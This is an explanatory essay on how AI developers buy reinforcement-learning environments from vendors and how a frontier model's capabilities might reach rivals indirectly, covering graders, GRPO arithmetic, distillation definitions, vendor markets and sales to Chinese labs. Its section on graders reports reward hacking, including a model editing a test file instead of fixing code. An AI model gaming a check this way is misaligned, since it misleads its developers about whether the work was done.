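# Distillation through RL environment vendors: how frontier labs' capabilities can reach competitors indirectly

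## Reinforcement-learning environments and distillation explained

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a web application, in which an AI model acts and receives a score. Developers use environments to train large language models by trial and error. They build some themselves and buy others from outside companies, or vendors, which often serve several developers at once. Vendors also use language models in their own work. A handful of developers own the strongest of these models, and their rivals also buy environments.

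Suppose a vendor uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to help write a programming exercise consisting of faulty software, a description of the fault, and tests that check a repair. The vendor then sells the exercise to one of Anthropic's competitors, which trains its own model on it. Some of Claude's ability may have reached the competitor's model, even though the competitor never sent Claude a query. The evidence for this covers only separate parts of the process. The newsletter andersonbcdefg describes building game environments with Claude's help for an open collection. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, report that vendors sell the same environments to more than one developer. The whole chain, from one company's model through a vendor into a rival's training run, is an inference from such reports.

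People disagree about whether this should be called distillation. Most people in the field now use that word for training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, but in the case above the competitor's model trains on its own attempts. Direct distillation here means training one model on outputs collected from another, typically through its API, the interface through which paying customers send queries. The vendor route means the indirect transfer of capability or know-how from one developer to another through a company that sells to both.

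### One task, from prompt to score

For example, a small billing program might have a bug that makes it reject invoices dated 29 February. Its code is kept in a repository, a folder of source files with a history of every change. The environment consists of the repository as it was just before anyone fixed the bug, an operating system to run it on, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A task is one assignment inside the environment, made of a prompt and a grader. The prompt might be "Invoices dated 29 February fail. Find the cause and repair it." The grader is the program, test suite or model that scores an attempt. Here it is a test suite, a set of short programs that each check one behaviour. The test with a leap-day invoice fails at the start and should pass after the repair, and the tests that already pass must still pass.

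The model opens some files, runs the program, changes a few lines and stops. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the record of what the model wrote and did is a trace, or trajectory. The grader runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. If two of the model's eight rollouts succeed, its pass rate on the task is 25%. The pass rate depends on the model, so a stronger one might repair the same program in seven of eight rollouts and a weaker one in none. The task may also come with a reference solution, a known correct repair that the buyer can use to check that the grader accepts a right answer.

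People in the industry use these terms more loosely. Barber and Denain note that a coding environment often holds a single task, so people use "environment" and "task" almost interchangeably, whereas a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks.

Writing a sound grader is harder than the example suggests, because models find ways to score well without doing the work, which engineers call reward hacking. In a careless version of the billing task, the model could find the fix in a later change in the repository's history. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes an outside evaluator catching Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing the test file instead of the code. Plenty of work, such as a slide deck, has no test suite. For such work, developers often use a model judge, a language model that scores the attempt against a written list of criteria, or rubric. OpenAI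 had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics for a set of health questions.

### How scores change a model

The arithmetic is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model makes a group of rollouts on one task, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and each receives a score r. The method then computes an "advantage" for every rollout i:

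A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean is the group's average score, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to these numbers. Other terms in the full formula limit how much one update can change the model.

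| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, while a group in which every attempt scores the same has none. If all eight repairs fail, each score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the compute used for the rollouts is wasted. The same happens when all eight succeed. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, addresses this by discarding any prompt on which the model always fails or always succeeds and continuing to sample. This can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the average number of attempts a model with pass rate p needs to get at least one success and one failure, which is 1/(p(1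 − p)) − 1. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 50 at 2%.

Buyers therefore care about a task's pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts, but 73% in 64. One interviewee also saw a use for some tasks at 0%, since these can become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

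GRPO is a public method, and the leading developers may well use something else. In 2025, Patel and AJ expected them to stay with private variants of Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that compares each result with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Under either algorithm, the score for the billing task reflects only whether the tests passed, so the model has to produce the repair in one of its own attempts.

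Training on scores alone can improve a model substantially. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model using only scores for correct answers and for the required format, with no worked examples at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What a buyer does with a task

Buyers mainly use purchased tasks for this kind of reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Benchmarking, the second use, needs the same prompt and grader but leaves the model unchanged. The buyer runs its model on the billing task and similar ones and records the pass rate.

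The third is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs. The buyer runs some model on the task, uses the grader to pick a successful rollout, and trains on its trace. One good trace is enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. One founder said that developers whose models trail the strongest ones lean towards SFT because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix".

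Training on a trace from the buyer's own model reinforces what that model could already sometimes do, while training on a trace from a competitor's model is direct distillation, with the vendor's task as the source of prompts and the vendor's grader as the filter. Vendors often cannot tell which their customers are doing. When asked whether customers used the environments to generate traces or to do reinforcement learning, another founder said that it "would be pretty hard to answer".

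### Two senses of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a large one, the teacher, assigned to every possible answer. Those probabilities carry more information than the answer alone. In their example, an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and the ratio between the two probabilities shows which things the teacher treats as similar. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they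 adjusted one number in the student, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Distillation now has a broader meaning. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on training language models defines it as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and shows how the older method simplifies to this. To match a teacher fully on a prompt s, the student would have to minimise −Σ q(u|s) log p(u|s), where q is the teacher's probability for an output u, p is the student's, and the sum runs over every text the teacher could write. That sum is too large to compute, so the engineer takes one likely output û from the teacher and minimises −log p(û|s) instead, which is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The student loses the fine detail in the teacher's probabilities, but the engineer no longer needs access to the teacher's internals. Anyone who can buy answers through an API can train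 a model this way, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing so with Claude.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the newer usage of "distillation" an abuse of terminology, but the method works. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on text that R1 had written, which Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classifies as training on generated text rather than on probabilities. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

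The vendor route fits neither sense neatly. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) discusses Chinese developers and API access, but the argument also applies to vendors. Beren argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on its own rollouts and "explicitly does not include training on distilled data from other models". On that view, a purchased task is practice material, whoever wrote it. Yet Beren also says that Western developers "distill" from human experts when they pay data companies for written reasoning. That broad use of the word would seem to cover a frontier model doing the same work.

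*The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, uses a much broader definition, which counts a stronger model's outputs as distillation even when they serve as "verification for RL". It also shows how quickly a broad definition becomes hard to apply. A developer might use a GPT model to make training data for a small document-reading model, use the small model to produce much more data, and train a third model on that. Lambert leaves open whether the third model is distilled from GPT.

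A model that trains on its own rollouts may still be distilling another model. In on-policy distillation, which everyone counts as distillation, the student trains on its own rollouts while a teacher's probabilities score each token. The source of the score seems a better criterion. When a test suite grades the billing task, the score depends on whether the code works, and a frontier model influences only the choice of fault and tests. When a frontier model is the judge, every score is one of its outputs, so the broad definition of distillation applies fairly naturally.

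Companies have reasons to care what counts as distillation. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, Microsoft AI advertises its model MAI-Thinking-1 as trained "without distillation from third party models". Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the technical report still describes synthetic environments in the reinforcement-learning stage. That does not contradict the claim, since Microsoft could have made the environments with its own models, but the claim is narrower than it sounds. Meta limited engineers' use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to internal documents seen by The Information, and one memo told teams to pause some tasks for fear that the tools' output would enter Meta's training data.

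### What could travel through a vendor

*DeepSeekMath* describes the main training methods in a common form. Each method takes a question and an output, then pushes the model towards or away from that output by some coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model being trained generates the outputs, and the coefficient depends on their scores. Capabilities can therefore transfer from another developer's model through the question, the output or the coefficient.

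Claude can influence the buyer's model through the questions it trains on. If Claude chose the leap-day fault, wrote the prompt and thought of the awkward cases that the tests cover, the buyer's model practises on a problem that Claude helped to design. Such tasks are valuable even without answers. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts with carefully designed environments for later reinforcement learning.

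Solutions and judgements packaged with a task enter at the other two points. A reference solution or successful trace that a frontier model wrote can become an output to imitate. If the buyer fine-tunes on it, the vendor has in effect delivered direct distillation. A rubric or model judge sets the coefficient, so training moves the buyer's model towards outputs that the rubric or judge scores highly.

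The formula does not cover the choice of questions, which reflects knowledge of what to train on. A vendor that has worked for a leading developer knows which skills that developer was paying for, how hard it wanted the tasks to be and which graders it rejected. The vendor's staff could bring this knowledge to the next client even if no language model was used in the work. Developers evidently think it worth protecting, since Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons for building environments in-house.

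## Who sells environments, and to whom

A vendor can pass capability between developers only if it sells to at least two of them, and many environment companies are barely large enough to do that. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that there were more than 35 such companies in January 2026, nearly all of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Most of the evidence of sales to rival developers concerns a few larger firms, which do much more business and also supply experts and written data.

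### The sellers

The start-ups tend to specialise. Some hire programmers overseas to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering a meal. A copy costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. Other start-ups build working replicas of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail and link them, so that a simulated colleague can interrupt the model halfway through a programming job with a different request. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering. Prime Intellect publishes its environments for any developer to use for free.

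Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Handshake found people to write and grade answers for language models before they moved into environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms mainly offer that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it. A Scale AI researcher interviewed in 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, a Chinese podcast transcript from October 2026, says that Mercor and Handshake started in recruitment, Scale AI ran a large network of crowd workers, and some newer companies generate their data synthetically. The researcher attributes part of the rise of Mercor and Surge to rubrics written by experts. Demand has since shifted towards environments, where a grader may check whether the model really wrote an entry to a database.

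Making a task usually takes both engineers, who build the software, and professionals such as accountants, doctors or lawyers, who think up the assignments, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. For one evaluation suite, Mercor recruited 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who each spent five to ten days building simulated companies with internal files, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026).

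Dagher also cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. Investors value the larger vendors highly. AfterQuery, a younger data firm, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and, according to press reports, $3.2 billion in September. The line between data firms and environment start-ups is also fading, since Mercor announced in July that it was buying Deeptune, one of the start-ups.

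Some environments come from neither group. Software companies know their own products best, and some have partnered with AI labs. Barber and Denain cite Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the terms are private.

### The buyers

Few companies train models large enough to need thousands of purchased tasks. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's main customers include the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer companies trying to catch up with them, such as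 Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. It is often a new company's first customer, signing an exclusive contract and sometimes advising on how to build environments. They suspect that Anthropic wants many competing vendors to push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and that it is hiring its own experts to avoid paying vendors' margins. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying. Google also owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it has less need to buy replicas of them.

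Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and sold to most of the large developers. After Meta took over much of the business, several of the others mostly stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were ordering. Yet the same developers share Mercor and Surge, so they apparently accept a vendor that also works for their rivals, as long as no rival owns it.

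Labs that share a vendor are also exposed to its security failures. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, and Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to the advantage that American developers get from specialised data. When material is stolen rather than sold, the vendor has no say over who gets it.

### Prices and the arithmetic of exclusivity

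Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter.

A vendor can sell a task exclusively to one developer or non-exclusively to any developer that wants it. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. That is a small sample, but the ratio can be used to work out when each kind of sale earns the vendor more.

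A vendor can sell a task to one developer exclusively, at a multiple of the non-exclusive price, or sell it non-exclusively to several. Making the task costs the same either way, so non-exclusive sale earns more when the number of buyers exceeds the multiple. For example, if the non-exclusive price is $1,000 and the multiple is 4.5, an exclusive deal brings in $4,500. The vendor would need at least five non-exclusive buyers, paying $5,000 in total, to earn more than that.

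Each extra customer also costs something to serve, since the vendor has to fit the task to that customer's systems and fix whatever breaks. If this costs c per customer, the condition becomes:

n(P − c) > kP − c

With c at $200, the vendor makes $800 from each non-exclusive sale and $4,300 from the exclusive one, and it now needs six buyers.

This may explain why the two main accounts of the market differ. Barber and Denain describe both exclusive and non-exclusive sales, while Kourabi and Patel say that most environment start-ups keep their products private and supply them under exclusive contracts. A start-up with three customers could earn at most $3,000 from non-exclusive sales of a task that it could sell once for $4,500. With the exclusive sale, it also gets the money at once and doesn't have to find other buyers. Non-exclusive sales suit a vendor with many clients, or a standard product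 that most developers want. If this explanation is right, the same task is more likely to reach several developers through a large data firm than through a start-up.

The number of likely buyers also depends on whom the vendor is willing to serve. Suppose five Western developers each have an even chance of buying a task. The vendor can expect 2.5 sales, and the exclusive deal is better. If it also sells to six Chinese developers with the same chance of buying, it can expect 5.5 sales, and non-exclusive sale is better. The probabilities are invented, and Chinese buyers may pay less, but each additional customer should still raise the price at which a vendor would agree to exclusivity. Chinese demand could therefore make it more expensive for a leading developer to keep a task to itself.

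A leading developer that pays extra for exclusive rights to a task mainly prevents its rivals from training on it. This is worth little if the task is easy to reproduce, as when a program extracts it automatically from a public code repository, and more if a team of specialists took weeks to build it. Exclusivity can also matter after the buyer has finished with a task, because a task that has become too easy for a leading developer's model may still be useful for training a weaker one. Without exclusivity, the vendor could then sell it to the weaker model's developer.

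Despite the contract, the vendor's staff keep what they learned while building the task and may be able to make a similar one for somebody else. The contract also does not bind other vendors, who can have the same idea.

The price multiple shows that some buyers value exclusivity at least that much, but the vendor's lost sales could account for its size. A vendor that gives up four or five possible sales would ask for about that multiple even if the buyer gained only a little from exclusivity. Dagher therefore seems too quick to take the multiple as a sign of how much advantage a developer gains from data that others lack.

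The developer also pays for the computing power used to train on each task, which Mechanize, itself a vendor, estimates at about $2,400. Including computing, a $1,000 task costs $3,400 and the exclusive version costs $6,900, about twice as much. Exclusivity for 10,000 such tasks would add $35 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026, so the largest developers could afford to buy many tasks exclusively if they thought it worthwhile.

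### Sales to Chinese developers

A Forbes investigation published on 5 August 2026 found that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. *The $500M Side Door*, an article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, describes the reporting in detail. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, sales staff from the American firms met Chinese developers who already knew what they wanted. Tencent, for example, had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

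The $500 million figure is weakly sourced. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance who had estimated the size of the market. No published accounts confirm it. The figure also covers training data of every kind. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that Forbes gave no separate figure for environments, so the amount Chinese developers spend on them is unknown.

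Forbes had more specific information about three vendors.

| Vendor | Reported business with Chinese developers | Response to Forbes |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026; a manager hired for the region | Declined to comment |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Does not disclose customers |
| Surge AI | Chief executive Edwin Chen travelled to China to meet developers' executives | Does not disclose customers |

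These figures account for only a small part of the $500 million total. Mercor was growing quickly, so it probably took in more than half of its $614 million for the half-year in the second quarter. If it took in $350 million that quarter, 2% would be $7 million, or $28 million over a year. Together with AfterQuery's $50 million, that makes less than a sixth of the total. Surge, Turing and many smaller firms could have earned the rest. If Surge had earned all of it, Chinese customers would have provided about two-fifths of the roughly $1 billion in yearly revenue that Kourabi and Patel estimated for the company in January. Yet they thought such firms earned most of their money from Western developers. So either the trade is spread over many vendors, or Surge has grown a lot since January, or the $500 million estimate is too high.

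The best evidence that a vendor sold an actual environment comes from an investigation that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on 11 November. According to EconoTimes, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, without establishing what the employee bought. ChinaTalk also named eight other companies in connection with work for Chinese developers: Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. It cautioned that the work and the evidence varied from company to company, and the list does not show that all nine sold environments.

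The reporting makes it plausible that some developers get the same material, though it doesn't show that Alibaba received the same environments as OpenAI or Anthropic. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. Roko's Basilisk says vendors earn their best margins on these ready-made datasets. Mercor has an obvious reason to want such a product, because it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and reselling a finished dataset takes far less of their labour.

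It is harder to establish whether purchased environments have improved Chinese models. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that they thought Surge was selling to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to the environments had "played a huge part" in the improvement of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They argue that when a company advertises better slide decks or spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from additional reinforcement learning. That may well be right, but Moonshot and Z.ai could have built some of the training tasks themselves or used public ones. Measuring the effect of the purchases would require comparing a model trained with Surge's environments to an otherwise identical model trained without them, and Kourabi and Patel report no such comparison.

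The claim has grown firmer as others have repeated it. Dagher, who wants the American government to ban these sales, introduces it as expert speculation but then quotes it without the words "we think" and "we believe", and changes "about $500 million" to "over $500 million". Kourabi and Patel are well-informed analysts, so their belief deserves some weight, but it is still a belief about two confidential business relationships.

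Chinese model builders also have foreign suppliers outside the United States. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* discusses Appen, a long-established Australian firm.

### The quarrel over Mercor

Mercor appears to expect this part of its business to grow. The company intended to open an office in Asia in 2027 and look for customers there, including Chinese developers, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

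The argument over such sales became public in early December 2026. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's article for the Russian business site RB.RU, which follows a report in Forbes. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

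The evidence for Mercor's Chinese business no longer comes only from anonymous sources, as it did in August, when the company declined to comment. The new percentage is lower than the 2% that Forbes reported for the second quarter, but they could both be right, because they may cover different periods and Mercor's total revenue has been rising. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and 1% of that is $20 million. That would still pay for 20,000 tasks at $1,000 each, although Mercor also sells other kinds of data and Foody gave no breakdown.

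Foody's denial does not cover every way a vendor can pass on a lab's capabilities. A vendor that has never copied a model or handed over a client's data could still sell tasks that its staff wrote with Claude's help, or whose design benefited from earlier work for OpenAI. The reporting does not establish that Mercor sold either kind of task to its Chinese customers.

The critics have something to gain. Micro1 and Scale compete with Mercor for the same American customers, who may prefer a vendor with no Chinese clients. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, posted on Scale's website on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) declared that Scale does not sell data to Chinese developers or train models for them, and that it has given up revenue as a result. The statement also presents Scale as a trustworthy supplier to the American military, and it appeared shortly after two House committees recommended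 that Congress examine the sales. Still, the policy seems to have cost Scale some business. Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, well before the present dispute.

### Chinese vendors

Chinese developers can also buy environments from domestic vendors, though the industry there is young. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that Chinese venture capital firms were trying to set up cheaper local competitors to the American vendors. By September, investors had valued one such company at $1 billion, about 33 times its $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, which covers the start-ups UniPat and Humanlaya. Mercor was seeking a valuation of $20 billion in July, ten times its annualized revenue. Orders and revenue are different measures, but investors were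 clearly paying for future growth.

The large Chinese developers are also recruiting experts directly. Alibaba's Siriser platform and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals to turn their work into training examples. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports pay of 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $15 to $74) per task, which can take hours. If an American vendor passes two-thirds of its price on to contractors, as Mercor does, they get about $130 for a task priced at $200 and about $1,300 for one priced at $2,000. The Chinese labour looks considerably cheaper, although this comparison overstates the gap because a training example may lack the software and grader that make up much of the work in an environment.

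Quality may be the greater difficulty. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe the environments Chinese vendors supply to Chinese developers as unreliable and prone to reward hacking. They also report that two-thirds of the environments the phone maker Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the repository's history, the same flaw the careless version of the billing task had. They hope to raise money for a team to audit such environments, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Bad environments are common elsewhere too. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors sell hastily made, buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

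Other observers have also found the Chinese industry weak. Dagher quotes Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring of 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. A co-founder of Z.ai has complained that high-quality data in China is fragmented. Both remarks help explain why Chinese developers buy abroad. But Lambert visited before the billion-dollar valuation, and in June China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in preparing training data, including data for reinforcement learning.

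If American vendors stopped selling to China, Chinese developers would probably face higher costs and some delay while local vendors improved. The effect would depend partly on how heavily those developers rely on reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much computing power for the later stages of training as for the first, and they expected successful local vendors to speed up the shift towards reinforcement learning if enough computing power was available. Those vendors could also use American models. A Chinese company with access to Claude could have it write faulty programs and tests, as an American company does, and Claude might then contribute to a rival's training without any American vendor taking part.

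## How frontier models help vendors make tasks

Vendors use language models at almost every stage of making a task, from filling a simulated office with documents to checking that the grader works. People still do much of the choosing and judging. Some steps leave much more of a frontier model's ability in the finished product than others.

### From an idea to a reference solution

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's Brendan Foody describes a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins write up a situation from a real project. They then outline a data room, which holds the emails, messages and files that a lawyer on the case would have, and specify even the size of each file. Language models help write the documents, and software loads them into a copy of Google Workspace. One task is to compare the maximum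 liability of an oil-tanker company with that of an energy company. The lawyers also write the rubric for scoring the answer.

People supply the subject and the legal judgement in this task, and the frontier model mostly writes documents for the buyer's model to search. The buyer's model trains on its own outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up the prose style of Claude or ChatGPT. The difficulties in the documents matter more, such as an email that contradicts a contract clause.

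A vendor can also automate part of choosing what its tasks are about. Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* describes how Browser Use, a company whose software lets AI agents operate websites, turns its users' requests into tasks. Staff labelled 900 requests in a twelve-hour session and wrote down a reason for each decision. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then tested 21 versions of a prompt meant to make Google's Gemini 3 Flash reach the same decisions. With the final version, Gemini matched the staff's decisions on 81% of the requests held back for testing and accepted about 13% of all candidates. This lets the company apply the staff's standard to far more requests than people could read.

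Building the application is mostly programming, which coding agents do well. In a June 2026 interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*, Foody expected models to be able to copy Slack from end to end within twelve months. That would save vendors a lot of money, since one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a good replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. But a faithful copy behaves the same whichever model wrote it, so the environment contains little that is specific to the model, except perhaps some bugs.

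Tests can retain much more. Suppose a vendor asks Claude to write the tests for the leap-day billing task. A hurried programmer might test only 2024. Claude might also test that the program rejects 29 February 2100, since 2100 is not a leap year. Any model that trains on the task then has to get the century rule right to pass, even if nobody at the buyer's company thought of it.

The prompt has to state every requirement the tests check. In *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws*, a talk about work at the data vendor Snorkel AI, Crawford (2026) names missing requirements as a common reason for rejecting a task. For instance, a prompt might ask for a list of names without duplicates, while the test also checks that the names are in their original order. The task then looks hard only because the model has to guess the unstated requirement.

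If a frontier model writes a task's reference solution, the vendor ships a sample of that model's output. *Task Criteria*, a guide for task writers from the vendor Abundant AI, sets out two checks of the tests and the solution. The tests must fail when no solution is applied, because otherwise a model could score without doing anything. They must pass when the reference solution is applied, because otherwise the task may be impossible. If either check goes wrong, the guide advises the writer to test the task locally and then give the results to "Claude Code or similar" to fix. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude may have written part of the tests or the solution even when a person wrote the rest.

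### Pipelines in which a model does most of the work

Researchers have published pipelines that automate nearly all of these steps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start from 100 existing tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests, and a container, which packages the operating system and software. The researchers first measure the pass rate of the model they intend to train. They then decide whether a new version of the task should be harder, easier or merely different. They assume that making a task harder lowers its pass rate by 0.25 and that simplifying it raises the rate by 0.25, with smaller shifts if the new version moves to a neighbouring skill. Each option gets a score that peaks when the predicted pass rate p is one half:

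F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

The model solved one file-processing task about 75% of the time. The pipeline gives a score of almost 1 to a harder version with a predicted pass rate of about 50%. It gives 0.47 to a version of equal difficulty and 0.05 to an easier one, so it makes the task harder.

A language model then rewrites the instruction, files, solution, tests and container together. One original task was to merge three contact lists into a single file, which the model in training always did successfully. The new version also specifies the order of the rows, the exact header and how to handle missing values, and the new solution and tests cover these requirements. Software builds the container, runs the solution and keeps the task only if the solution passes the tests. Wu and colleagues needed 291 attempts and about 2.9 million tokens to obtain 100 such tasks. This check catches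 solutions and tests that disagree, but it can miss a misunderstanding that the model has written into both.

Wu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B on the 100 new tasks. For comparison, they also trained it on 100 tasks from each of three simpler methods, which give the task-writing model the same kind of request regardless of the pass rate. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

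| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Close variants of the originals | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| New tasks in the same field | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Deeper or broader versions | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

Tasks written by a model can evidently improve a model, and matching them to the trainee's pass rate seems to help a little more. But the results give almost no evidence about transfer between companies, because Wu and colleagues never name the model that wrote the tasks. It could have been a frontier model or Qwen itself. They mention GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4 only for polishing the paper's English. They also report no training run on the 100 original tasks, so it is unclear how much the rewriting added.

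*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) names the model that wrote its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude proposed tasks, removed poor ones, built the environments and graders, and fixed defects, while two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5, tried the tasks out. The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an older Alibaba model, on office jobs such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. Before training, the model solved 14.3% of the tasks in the ClawEval benchmark on all three attempts. This rose to 21.7% after it learned to imitate 892 traces from MiniMax-M2.5, and to 31.7% after reinforcement learning on 343 tasks. On two other benchmarks, reinforcement learning added only 1.6 and 4.5 points.

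This experiment comes close to the vendor route, since Alibaba's model improved by training on tasks that Anthropic's Claude had written. Showing that the gain came from Claude's ability would still require comparing these tasks with similar ones written by people or a weaker model.

Running the models in such pipelines costs very little. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, *ClawEnvKit* (2026) produced 1,040 environments for $80 in API fees, or about 8 cents each. The usual price of a task is many times higher, so buyers must be paying mainly for something other than the writing, and part of that is probably checking. Crawford reports that Snorkel trained the same model twice, with equal computing power and equal numbers of tasks. Tasks that had passed Snorkel's quality checks improved the model by about 6%, and tasks that had failed them by about 1%. Crawford does not name the model or the benchmark,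 and Snorkel sells quality control, but it is plausible that tasks that pass the checks improve a model more.

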